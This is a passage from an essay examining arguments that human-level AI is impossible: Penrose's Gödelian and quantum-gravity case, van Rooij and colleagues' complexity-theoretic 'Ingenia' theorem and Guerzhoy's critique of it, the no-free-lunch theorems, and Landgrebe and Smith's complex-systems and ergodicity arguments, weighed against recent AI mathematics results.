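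Feferman, a leading logician, objected to Penrose's argument even though he thought computational models of the mind were extremely implausible. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, he wrote that the argument did nothing to strengthen his view. He also found several technical errors in Penrose's book. Penrose largely accepted that they were errors, and Feferman did not consider them fatal. Feferman recalled that Gödel had concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose's argument requires the first option, but Gödel's theorem does not exclude the second.

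### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers thought most readers had missed. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all of her mathematical reasoning. Because she trusts that reasoning, she can infer from this supposition that F is sound, without having to inspect F. Adding the statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound if she is F. She concludes that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. She reached this conclusion using only F and the supposition that she is F, yet F′ cannot prove the statement, so she cannot be F.

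Chalmers found no quick refutation, but he traced the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty that her own beliefs are true. If she believes the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", she believes something false. If she is certain that she never believes anything false, she can conclude that she does not believe the sentence, which means that it is true. She then believes it, which contradicts her conclusion. This reasoning does not assume that she is a computer. Chalmers concluded that perfect confidence in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is computable, so Penrose was wrong to blame the assumption that it is.

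Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the mathematician asserts only statements of the form "this computation never stops", because the troublesome sentence about belief is not of that form. He described an imaginary believer that is always right about whether computations stop and can trust itself without contradiction. This shows that some kinds of self-trust are harmless, but Penrose's believer can safely trust itself because he defined it as infallible. Mathematicians have no guarantee of being right, even when they stick to questions about computations.

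Some people still use the Gödel argument against AGI. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an October 2025 essay from Against Professional Philosophy, sets it out in five steps but grants that it depends on strong assumptions about ideal human insight, which an opponent can reject. No known theorem proves those assumptions. The logical half of Penrose's argument therefore leaves open whether human thought is computable, so the evidence for his case has to come from physics.

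### Gravity and microtubules

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of different states such as two positions. A measurement always finds the particle in just one of those states. Physicists call the change from a superposition to a single state collapse, and they disagree about whether it is a real physical event. Penrose (1990) argued that collapse is real, that the physics between the quantum scale and the everyday scale is incomplete, and that the missing theory will turn out to be non-computable. He acknowledged that most physicists saw no need for a new theory.

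His proposal is that gravity causes the collapse. According to general relativity, mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would involve two different curvatures at once. Penrose thinks that this is unstable and lasts for a time of roughly

*τ* = *ħ* / *E*_G,

where *E*_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass is displaced, the larger *E*_G is and the sooner the collapse happens. A single proton could stay in a superposition for millions of years, but a speck of dust would collapse in a small fraction of a second.

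The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested where this might happen in the brain. Neurons, like other cells, contain microtubules, hollow tubes that support the cell and act as tracks for moving material. They are made of tubulin, a protein whose molecules can change shape. In the theory that he and Penrose developed, known as orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of different shapes. When the superposition reaches the gravitational threshold, it collapses into one pattern of shapes, and the selection of that pattern would be the non-computable step. Penrose expected a single collapse to involve at least thousands of neurons and to change the strengths of the connections between them.

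Penrose gave little reason to think that this choice is non-computable. He described his grounds as "admittedly far from conclusive", and noted that similar theories of collapse make the outcome purely random. Randomness would not help his argument, because a computer can use a random number generator. His argument requires the choice to follow a definite pattern that no program can reproduce, and to help people understand things.

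Penrose's argument makes this requirement even harder to meet. Turing imagined an oracle machine, a computer with an extra device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will stop. Penrose acknowledged that a Gödel-style argument also applies to oracle machines, and to machines with more powerful oracles that answer the same question about machines with weaker ones. A physical process that solved the halting problem would therefore not be enough, because the missing theory must go beyond all of these machines. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson describes responding to a talk in which Penrose still combined Gödel, quantum gravity, microtubules and uncomputability.

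### The experimental evidence

Superpositions are fragile because contact with surrounding particles destroys the link between their parts, a process known as decoherence. The brain is warm, wet and crowded, which makes such contact hard to avoid. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and Penrose had associated conscious events with times such as 25 milliseconds, about 250 billion times longer.

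Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model. After changing the size of the superposition and the electrical properties he had assumed, they calculated that it would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water and a layer of charged particles might close the gap by shielding the microtubules, and that the cell's energy supply might help to maintain the superposition. Both papers were theoretical, so they settled little about living neurons. A collapse after 25 milliseconds corresponds to an *E*_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

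Physicists have tested the proposed collapse itself. In a simple version of the theory that Penrose and the physicist Lajos Diósi developed independently, collapse makes charged particles jiggle and give off faint radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for this radiation with a germanium detector under about 1,400 metres of rock at Gran Sasso in Italy. The predicted amount of radiation depends on how far the mass of each atomic nucleus is spread out. The natural value for the crystal, about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, predicts more radiation than the detector measured. To agree with the measurements, the spread would have to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, more than ten times larger.

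This ruled out only the simplest version of the theory, since Penrose had never specified in detail how collapse unfolds. Some of the same physicists, working with Diósi, applied the result to the brain in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory* (2022) and concluded that the simplest forms of orchestrated objective reduction were highly implausible. The surviving forms would need superpositions of tubulin far larger and longer-lived than any physicists had achieved in the laboratory.

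Recent work on microtubules has been more encouraging for Hameroff. In a 2024 study in *eNeuro*, Khan, Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. This fits the idea that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules. But the experiment did not measure quantum superposition, and the delay could have occurred without it, because microtubules also have ordinary functions inside neurons.

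Babcock, Kurian and colleagues (2024) studied light instead, in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*. Tryptophan, a building block of proteins, fluoresces under ultraviolet light. Their calculations predicted that more than 100,000 tryptophan units in microtubules could act together and emit light faster than they would separately, and their fluorescence measurements agreed with the predicted increase in brightness. This is good evidence of a collective quantum effect at ordinary temperatures. However, the brightest states last only hundreds of femtoseconds, or less than a trillionth of a second, and the experiment used purified proteins rather than brains.

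Finding a long-lived superposition in a living neuron would not be evidence that the brain does anything non-computable. As Nielsen noted, ordinary computers can in principle simulate anything quantum computers can, though not always as fast. If neurons use quantum effects, building AGI might require quantum computers, which would be a practical barrier for anyone without good ones. To establish Penrose's barrier in principle, researchers would also have to discover that the collapse of superpositions follows a non-computable law and that thinking depends on it.

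It is hard to see how an experiment could show directly that the brain relies on physics that computers cannot reproduce. Some program could output any finite set of measurements, if only by storing the results and printing them. Penrose compared the problem to finding out whether nature is deterministic. Physicists can't observe determinism directly, but they can test a theory in other ways and then work out mathematically whether the theory is deterministic. That is a fair answer, but Penrose had no complete theory to test.

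Even if the brain does rely on physics that computers cannot reproduce, that would rule out general intelligence only in computers, not in other devices that used the same physics. Penrose himself wrote in 1990 that a properly intelligent device would have to harness that physics. He preferred not to call such a device a machine, and said nobody yet knew enough to build one, even in principle.

### What has happened in machine mathematics

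Penrose's ideas also led him to guess, in 1990, that no ordinary computer could properly pass the Turing test, at least in the foreseeable future. In 1996 he wrote that "sensitive enough questioning" would usually expose a computer without genuine understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with an imaginary robot mathematician, and Penrose said he certainly did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse so easily and intelligently. Chatbots now do, so he was wrong about that. His remark about questioning has held up better, since today's models still make strange mistakes, but he never specified how much questioning should be enough.

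Mathematics is a more relevant test because Penrose thought the non-computable ability was clearest there. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, was designed to challenge specialists. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 was introduced in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The comparison is not exact because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the increase is far too large for the corrections to explain.

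Unlike the questions on such a test, hundreds of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind had no known answers. AI's early record on them was mixed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, and knew of no earlier solution.

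OpenAI then released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, all from a model that is not publicly available. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they include a claimed result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a proof passes the check, the main remaining questions are whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. By 7 October, outside mathematicians had had only a day to examine the collection, so it was too early to know how many of the manuscripts contained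 real discoveries.

Computers cannot refute the Gödel argument by proving theorems, however many they prove. Lucas never denied that a machine could prove any particular theorem. If a theorem has a proof in a formal system, a computer can eventually find it by checking every possible proof in order of length. Feferman thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians work this way. They rely on experience, insight and inspiration, and he believed that machines could not share the understanding involved. The new systems don't check every possible proof either, because that would take far too long. They have to pick out promising ideas, so their success counts against Feferman's belief and against Penrose's expectation that computers would fall short for lack of understanding.

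Penrose could reply that today's models borrow their understanding from people, because they learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. He made a similar objection when a critic suggested that a computer could store answers to every mathematical question, saying that whoever supplied the answers would need to understand them. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's proofs, and a new proof cannot simply be a copy of an old one.

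Penrose has a better reply for proofs checked by Lean. People chose the axioms and judged them trustworthy, and the machine only had to work within them, so he could say that the non-computable insight lies in that judgement. That would confine the insight to a very small part of mathematics, and people have made mistakes there. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. A machine that left the choice of axioms to people could still do almost everything else that mathematicians do.

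## Has complexity theory shown that human-like AI cannot be learned from data?

Even if a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, finding the right program might take too long. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that it would. Unlike Penrose, they accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. They argue that nobody can find it by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because that task is intractable. They conclude that AGI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and they call today's seemingly human-like AI systems "decoys".

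### The AI-by-Learning problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The string for *s* has length *n*. Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a roughly human way.

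"Roughly" here means very roughly. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, the program must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability if it chose behaviours at random, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin above that. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, so that random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably, and one success in 10,000 attempts could be enough.

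The Ingenia theorem is the claim that no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The low standard is supposed to make the result more impressive. If Ingenia can't do even slightly better than random choice with perfect data, real engineers with messy data seem to have no hope of building AGI.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could use the solution to solve another quickly. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring, because

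*ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*²) / 2.

A machine that can only add, subtract, halve and square can still multiply 7 by 5. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, squares all three numbers to get 49, 25 and 144, subtracts 49 and 25 from 144 to get 70, and halves that to get 35. So if multiplication were intractable, squaring would be intractable too.

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a size limit *k* and a set of samples, each consisting of a string of *n* digits and a label of 0 or 1. They are promised that either some efficient program within the size limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must say which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this is NP-hard, even though the two possibilities are so far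 apart. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and code-breaking that researchers have tried to solve quickly for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the Ingenia theorem depends on that belief as well.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

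1. Give the samples to the learning method, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, with *K* equal to *k*.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method must sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the probability that it fails 100,000 times in a row is about 1 in 22,000. If no program beats chance, the learning method can't produce one that does, and a large enough test will show this. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the learning method can't exist.

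### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

The squaring example also shows how a reduction can go wrong. Suppose a machine can square only powers of ten, which it does by doubling the number of zeros. It can't help multiply 7 by 5, so squaring powers of ten would still be easy even if multiplication were intractable. A reduction works only if the machine can handle every input the reduction gives it.

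In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies this mistake. In step 1, the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on these samples and still be what Ingenia wanted. Van Rooij and colleagues first describe the data as human behaviour, but the proof in their appendix assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution" the data come from, provided a computer can generate the samples in polynomial time.

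The proof can work with that assumption, but it then shows only that no fast method learns every pattern a computer can generate. Computer scientists have known similar results since the 1980s. Without the assumption, the theorem would be about human behaviour, but it is unproven.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, chess players make legal moves, and most sentences people write are grammatical. Guerzhoy points out that limiting the data to what a computer can generate still allows strings of nonsense that no one would write.

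Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make learning to label ImageNet intractable. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether programs can recognise objects, and the proof would work the same way if the situations were photographs and the behaviours were the names of the objects in them. But in 2012 a neural network learned to label ImageNet well. In the standard test, with 1,000 categories and five guesses per picture, its guesses included the correct label about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, a task too simple for success to be explained by luck.

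Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions give a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. This would follow if the conditions only made the task easier, but they also make it harder by requiring the learning method to cope with data that no human would produce.

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. That is hard to believe. Writing is a form of human behaviour, and picking the next word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be right 0.002% of the time. Language models are right far more often, even when the situation is a text thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at any particular length can't refute it. But then the theorem can't be used to predict failure at any given length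 either, including the lengths that matter to people.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about satisfiability, or SAT, one of the best-known NP-hard problems. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which can be met in several ways, and the question is whether anything meets them all. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Cal, and has four conditions:

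- Ann or Bob must come.
- Ann stays away or Cal comes.
- Bob stays away or Cal comes.
- Ann or Cal must stay away.

The host first tries inviting Ann. The second condition then requires Cal to come, but the fourth requires Cal to stay away, so Ann can't come. Without Ann, Bob and Cal must both come, which meets all four conditions.

This is an example of 2-SAT, in which each condition can be met in at most two ways. Ruling out one way forces the other, so the host never has to guess again in the middle of a chain. If a guess leads to no contradiction, the host can keep it, because every condition it affects has already been met. With 1,000 possible guests, this takes at most 2,000 guesses, although there are about 10³⁰¹ possible guest lists. When conditions can be met in three ways, ruling out one still leaves a choice between two, and the guesses can multiply. No known method avoids explosive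 growth on every list of such conditions.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the host can't tell from SAT being NP-hard whether a particular guest list will be hard to find. To show that learning human behaviour is intractable, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues never do this, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is one of the easy ones.

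### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems give a more general reason why no method can learn everything. Suppose there are eight inputs, each with a correct answer of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the answers to five of them. The other three answers have eight possible combinations, all of which fit what the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts, it will get an average of 1.5 out of 3 right across those combinations, which is no better than tossing a coin. So if every pattern is equally likely, no learning method is better than any other at predicting answers it hasn't seen.

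A related theorem concerns how much data a learner needs. For any learning method and any number of examples, there is some source of data on which the method has a substantial chance of getting at least an eighth of new cases wrong, even though a perfect rule exists. The difficult source can change as the number of examples increases, so the theorem doesn't imply that a learner will keep failing on any single source however much data it gets. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues study how quickly errors fall when the source stays the same and the learner gets more data, which is closer to the problem engineers face.

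Learning works in practice because patterns in the world are not all equally likely, and a learner can have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning that it detects the same small features, such as edges, everywhere in a picture. Once it has learned to recognise a cat's ear in one corner, it doesn't have to relearn it for the others. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the pictures would contain the same information, but this bias would be of little use. The no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to a world of scrambled pictures and to ours.

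The form of a learner's answer can matter just as much. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant showed that, on standard assumptions, no fast method can learn rules such as "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)" from every possible source of data if the learner has to state its answer in the same form. But this rule is equivalent to "(*a* or *c*) and (*a* or *d*) and (*b* or *c*) and (*b* or *d*)", and rules of that form are easy to learn. The learner lists every possible "or" condition on two items and crosses out each one that a positive example breaks. With 100 items and their opposites, it starts with fewer than 20,000 conditions.

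Some patterns are hard for one kind of learner and easy for another. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses some positions in strings of 0s and 1s. The answer for each string is whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. The other player must choose a neural network to learn this rule from examples, and a standard training method that adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its errors. For long strings, training almost certainly fails. School algebra can find the secret positions, however, because each example gives an equation about them. For strings of 100 digits, a little over 100 examples are usually enough.

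The no-free-lunch theorems apply to people too. A child who learns to speak must go beyond the sentences she has heard, and she could do no better than chance if all continuations were equally likely. So these theorems can't show that people have an ability that machines must lack. They don't rule out a different sort of unknown barrier, since people may have a useful inductive bias that engineers never manage to reproduce. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a good enough bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that we can't.

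### The dispute since 2024

Van Rooij's summaries of the theorem vary. Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a talk in which she presented it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification is important because every successful learning method makes assumptions about which models are likely to be right. She has also stressed that the proof covers only data that a computer can generate efficiently, but that restriction doesn't connect the hard cases with human behaviour.

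She still makes the claim. In a 2026 article announced by Radboud University, where she works, she and Guest treat the theorem as proved and conclude that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. In the announcement, she warns researchers against relying on AI "as if it's a cheat code", which may be good advice for psychologists but doesn't fix the proof.

Guerzhoy's critique appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he then sorted doubts about language models by the kind of limit they imply. He found that many amount to the claim that a model could represent the necessary skill but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their version precisely enough for someone to find the mistake.

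Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either something extraordinarily unlikely happened here or the common belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is false. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the common belief. He makes a mistake here similar to the one he found in the theorem. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and we can learn little about that from one success on one planet after billions of years.

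Hirahara's later work also suggests that a repaired proof would need different foundations. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, considers a hypothetical world where problems in NP are hard even on average, but one-way functions don't exist. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on such functions. The paper shows that strong learning algorithms would exist in that world, so hard problems alone aren't enough to make learning hopeless in the ordinary case. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions do exist in our world. If they are right, some data are unlearnable, but that leaves open whether human behaviour is among them.

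*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) makes the narrower argument that general intelligence needs exact learning, which means being right in every case. Machine learning usually aims to be right in most cases. The paper cites experiments in which researchers trained the type of neural network behind language models on addition or multiplication. None of the networks became perfect on numbers longer than those in their training. This is a weakness, but people aren't perfect at long multiplication either, and they use calculators when it matters. AI can use them too, so the result is better evidence that AI needs tools than that AGI faces a barrier.

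### The infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth published a claimed proof that AGI is impossible, which he calls the infinite choice barrier. He argues that in certain infinite sets of problems, any program will answer at least one problem far less well than possible. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has some given property. But a program can still have the property. No procedure can decide for every program whether it doubles its input, but a program that does so is easy to write. Schlereth also says that a machine with a fixed set of symbols can't invent new concepts, so one that knew only Newton's physics could never reach relativity. But existing symbols can express new concepts, as they did when Einstein published relativity using the ordinary alphabet. Schlereth's standard of success is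 also far too high, because AGI only has to match people, and no person gives a nearly perfect answer to every problem in an infinite set. He accepts that people who decide such questions "may still be wrong", so by his standard they would not be generally intelligent.

### What would a valid proof need?

A proof that human-like AI can't be learned from data would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least a property that human behaviour definitely has and that makes it hard to learn. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model the mind mathematically, such a description will be hard to find. The proof would also have to define "human-like" exactly and cover every feasible learner, whatever its inductive bias.

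One way to repair the proof might be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers people's ability to carry out algorithms, some of which are very hard to work out from their results. For example, a person can encrypt a message by combining it with a secret string of random digits. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted message without the secret string, but neither could another person. Other cases are less clear, because people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning might become much easier if the training data included their working, or easier still if it included a computer program for the same calculation. A repaired proof would have to show that some behaviour stays unlearnable even with this help, and that AGI needs that behaviour.

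The proof would also need actual numbers to show that the required computation becomes infeasible for situations as complex as the ones people deal with.

Even then, the proof would rule out only one route to AGI. Ingenia has to imitate people from examples, but AGI only has to do their work. In 2017 the program AlphaZero, given the rules but no human games, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself. It wins even though it would imitate a human player badly, since it makes moves that people wouldn't consider.

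## Are minds too complex to be modelled?

The proof that van Rooij and colleagues offered would apply to labelling photographs as much as to imitating people, so it could not show that people are especially hard to imitate. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, try to show exactly that. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

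1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system that produce thought.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
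6. So AGI is impossible.

Faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has built or trained. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think that even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow is impossible. They mean this as a mathematical claim, like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, which follow explicit equations, as a pendulum clock does. In a complex system, the parts influence one another, energy keeps flowing through the system, and behaviour depends on the surroundings. Even the variables needed to describe the system can change. For example, a model of a conversation about train times might track the destination and the hour, but need different variables once one of the speakers starts crying.

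### A gamble that grows and shrinks

Their October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rests the case on ergodicity. If *X*(*t*) is a quantity that varies over time, a process is ergodic with respect to *X* when

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*].

The left side is the average along a single, infinitely long history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. Someone who rolls a die a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million people who roll once each.

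Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes all her money on every toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so the average wealth across a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many tails as heads. One of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out at √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. She loses about 5% a round.

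Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while the player in the middle has about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold most of the money. Someone who got 70 heads, for example, has about $47 million.

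### From the gamble to training data

A machine that learns from examples faces a similar gap between what it has seen and what will happen to it, according to Landgrebe and Smith. Training looks for a function *f* that makes the average error on *n* examples small:

(1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *ℓ* measures how far the prediction *f*(*x*ᵢ) is from the right answer *y*ᵢ. With enough examples, statistical theory can guarantee that the error will stay small in use, but only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets in use will always come from a different distribution. They conclude that no amount of data can adequately represent human behaviour.

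A program trained to read X-rays at one hospital often does worse at another with different equipment and patients.

But a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. In this gamble, the coin and the multipliers never change, so anyone who watches one player for a few hundred rounds can learn both multipliers, see that the coin is roughly fair, and work out what will happen to the whole crowd. If they record changes in the logarithm of her wealth, even the two averages agree, because each round adds about 0.41 or subtracts about 0.51. An ergodic process can also be unpredictable. For example, tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one.

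Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they think lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. If so, those systems are hard to model because they lack patterns, and the argument from ergodicity adds little. Another of their examples suggests that non-ergodic systems can have plenty of patterns. They say that the molecules in a bottle of water at rest behave ergodically, and that heating the bottle makes them behave non-ergodically. Yet cooks routinely predict what heated water will do. People are much harder to predict than water, but their behaviour also has patterns, such as answering greetings, following grammar and stopping at red lights.

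A machine may also succeed without a guarantee. Astronomers worked out the laws of motion from planets and moons, and engineers later used the same laws to predict the paths of artificial satellites before any existed. How well learning carries over depends on what the old and new cases have in common, and a theorem that assumes identical distributions doesn't settle that question.

The essay also answers the argument that neural networks must be able to model the mind because they can represent almost anything. Mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer (units between its input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith rightly reply that this doesn't show that training will find the right network. They also doubt that there is a stable function to find. But they grant that "representational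 capacity is not the bottleneck", so their barrier, like van Rooij's, concerns what a machine can learn.

### Learning while in use

People face the same problem as machines, just as they do with the no-free-lunch theorems. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain escapes it because it needs no preparation for new situations. But if the brain handles new situations reliably, it must be using patterns they share with situations the person or her ancestors met before, and a machine might learn those patterns too.

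Machines can adapt after training, which weakens Landgrebe and Smith's case. They stress in their book that even "self-learning" models behave deterministically once they are in use, and most language models do keep their internal numbers fixed while people talk to them. But a fixed model can still adapt, because its reply depends on the whole conversation so far. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers told the language model GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. This ability to use context also weakens the objection that there is no stable function to learn. A person's reply to a given question may change from day to day because of what has happened in between, but a model can include those events in its input.

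Such adaptation is limited, because a model loses what it learned in a conversation unless someone stores it and supplies it again later. Engineers can retrain the network on new material, but it then tends to lose some of what it knew. A new employee gets better at a job over months with far less of either problem. AGI may therefore need a better way of learning over long periods, and engineers may not find one. That would be a practical barrier, but the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't imply that it would be permanent.

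Landgrebe and Smith predict in their 2026 essay that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model handles. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, since most long sentences are new and a model that couldn't handle them couldn't hold a conversation. The AI-produced proof for Erdős problem 728 was also new, as far as Tao knew. Landgrebe and Smith probably mean unfamiliar kinds of situation, which would be a fairer test, but they don't specify how unfamiliar a situation must be. They also discount most existing test results because they consider the tests unreliable.

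### Does AGI need a perfect model?

*In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a journal issue about the book, points out that the book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that mastery of language was necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to reply suitably in any given conversation. Chatbots still reply badly in some conversations, but they manage far more of them than this claim would suggest. Simon (2023) nevertheless called the book formidable in a review, and thought its main argument was original and deserved philosophers' attention.

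The most detailed reply in the journal issue is Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). It points out that step 4 of the argument could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems in the required way, which Rapaport calls an "epistemic cannot", or that no mathematics ever could, which he calls a "logical cannot". The conclusion that AGI is impossible needs the logical version, but a survey of methods that have failed so far supports only the epistemic one. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof about mathematics yet to be invented that is comparable to Turing's proof about the halting problem, which covers every program that anyone will ever write.

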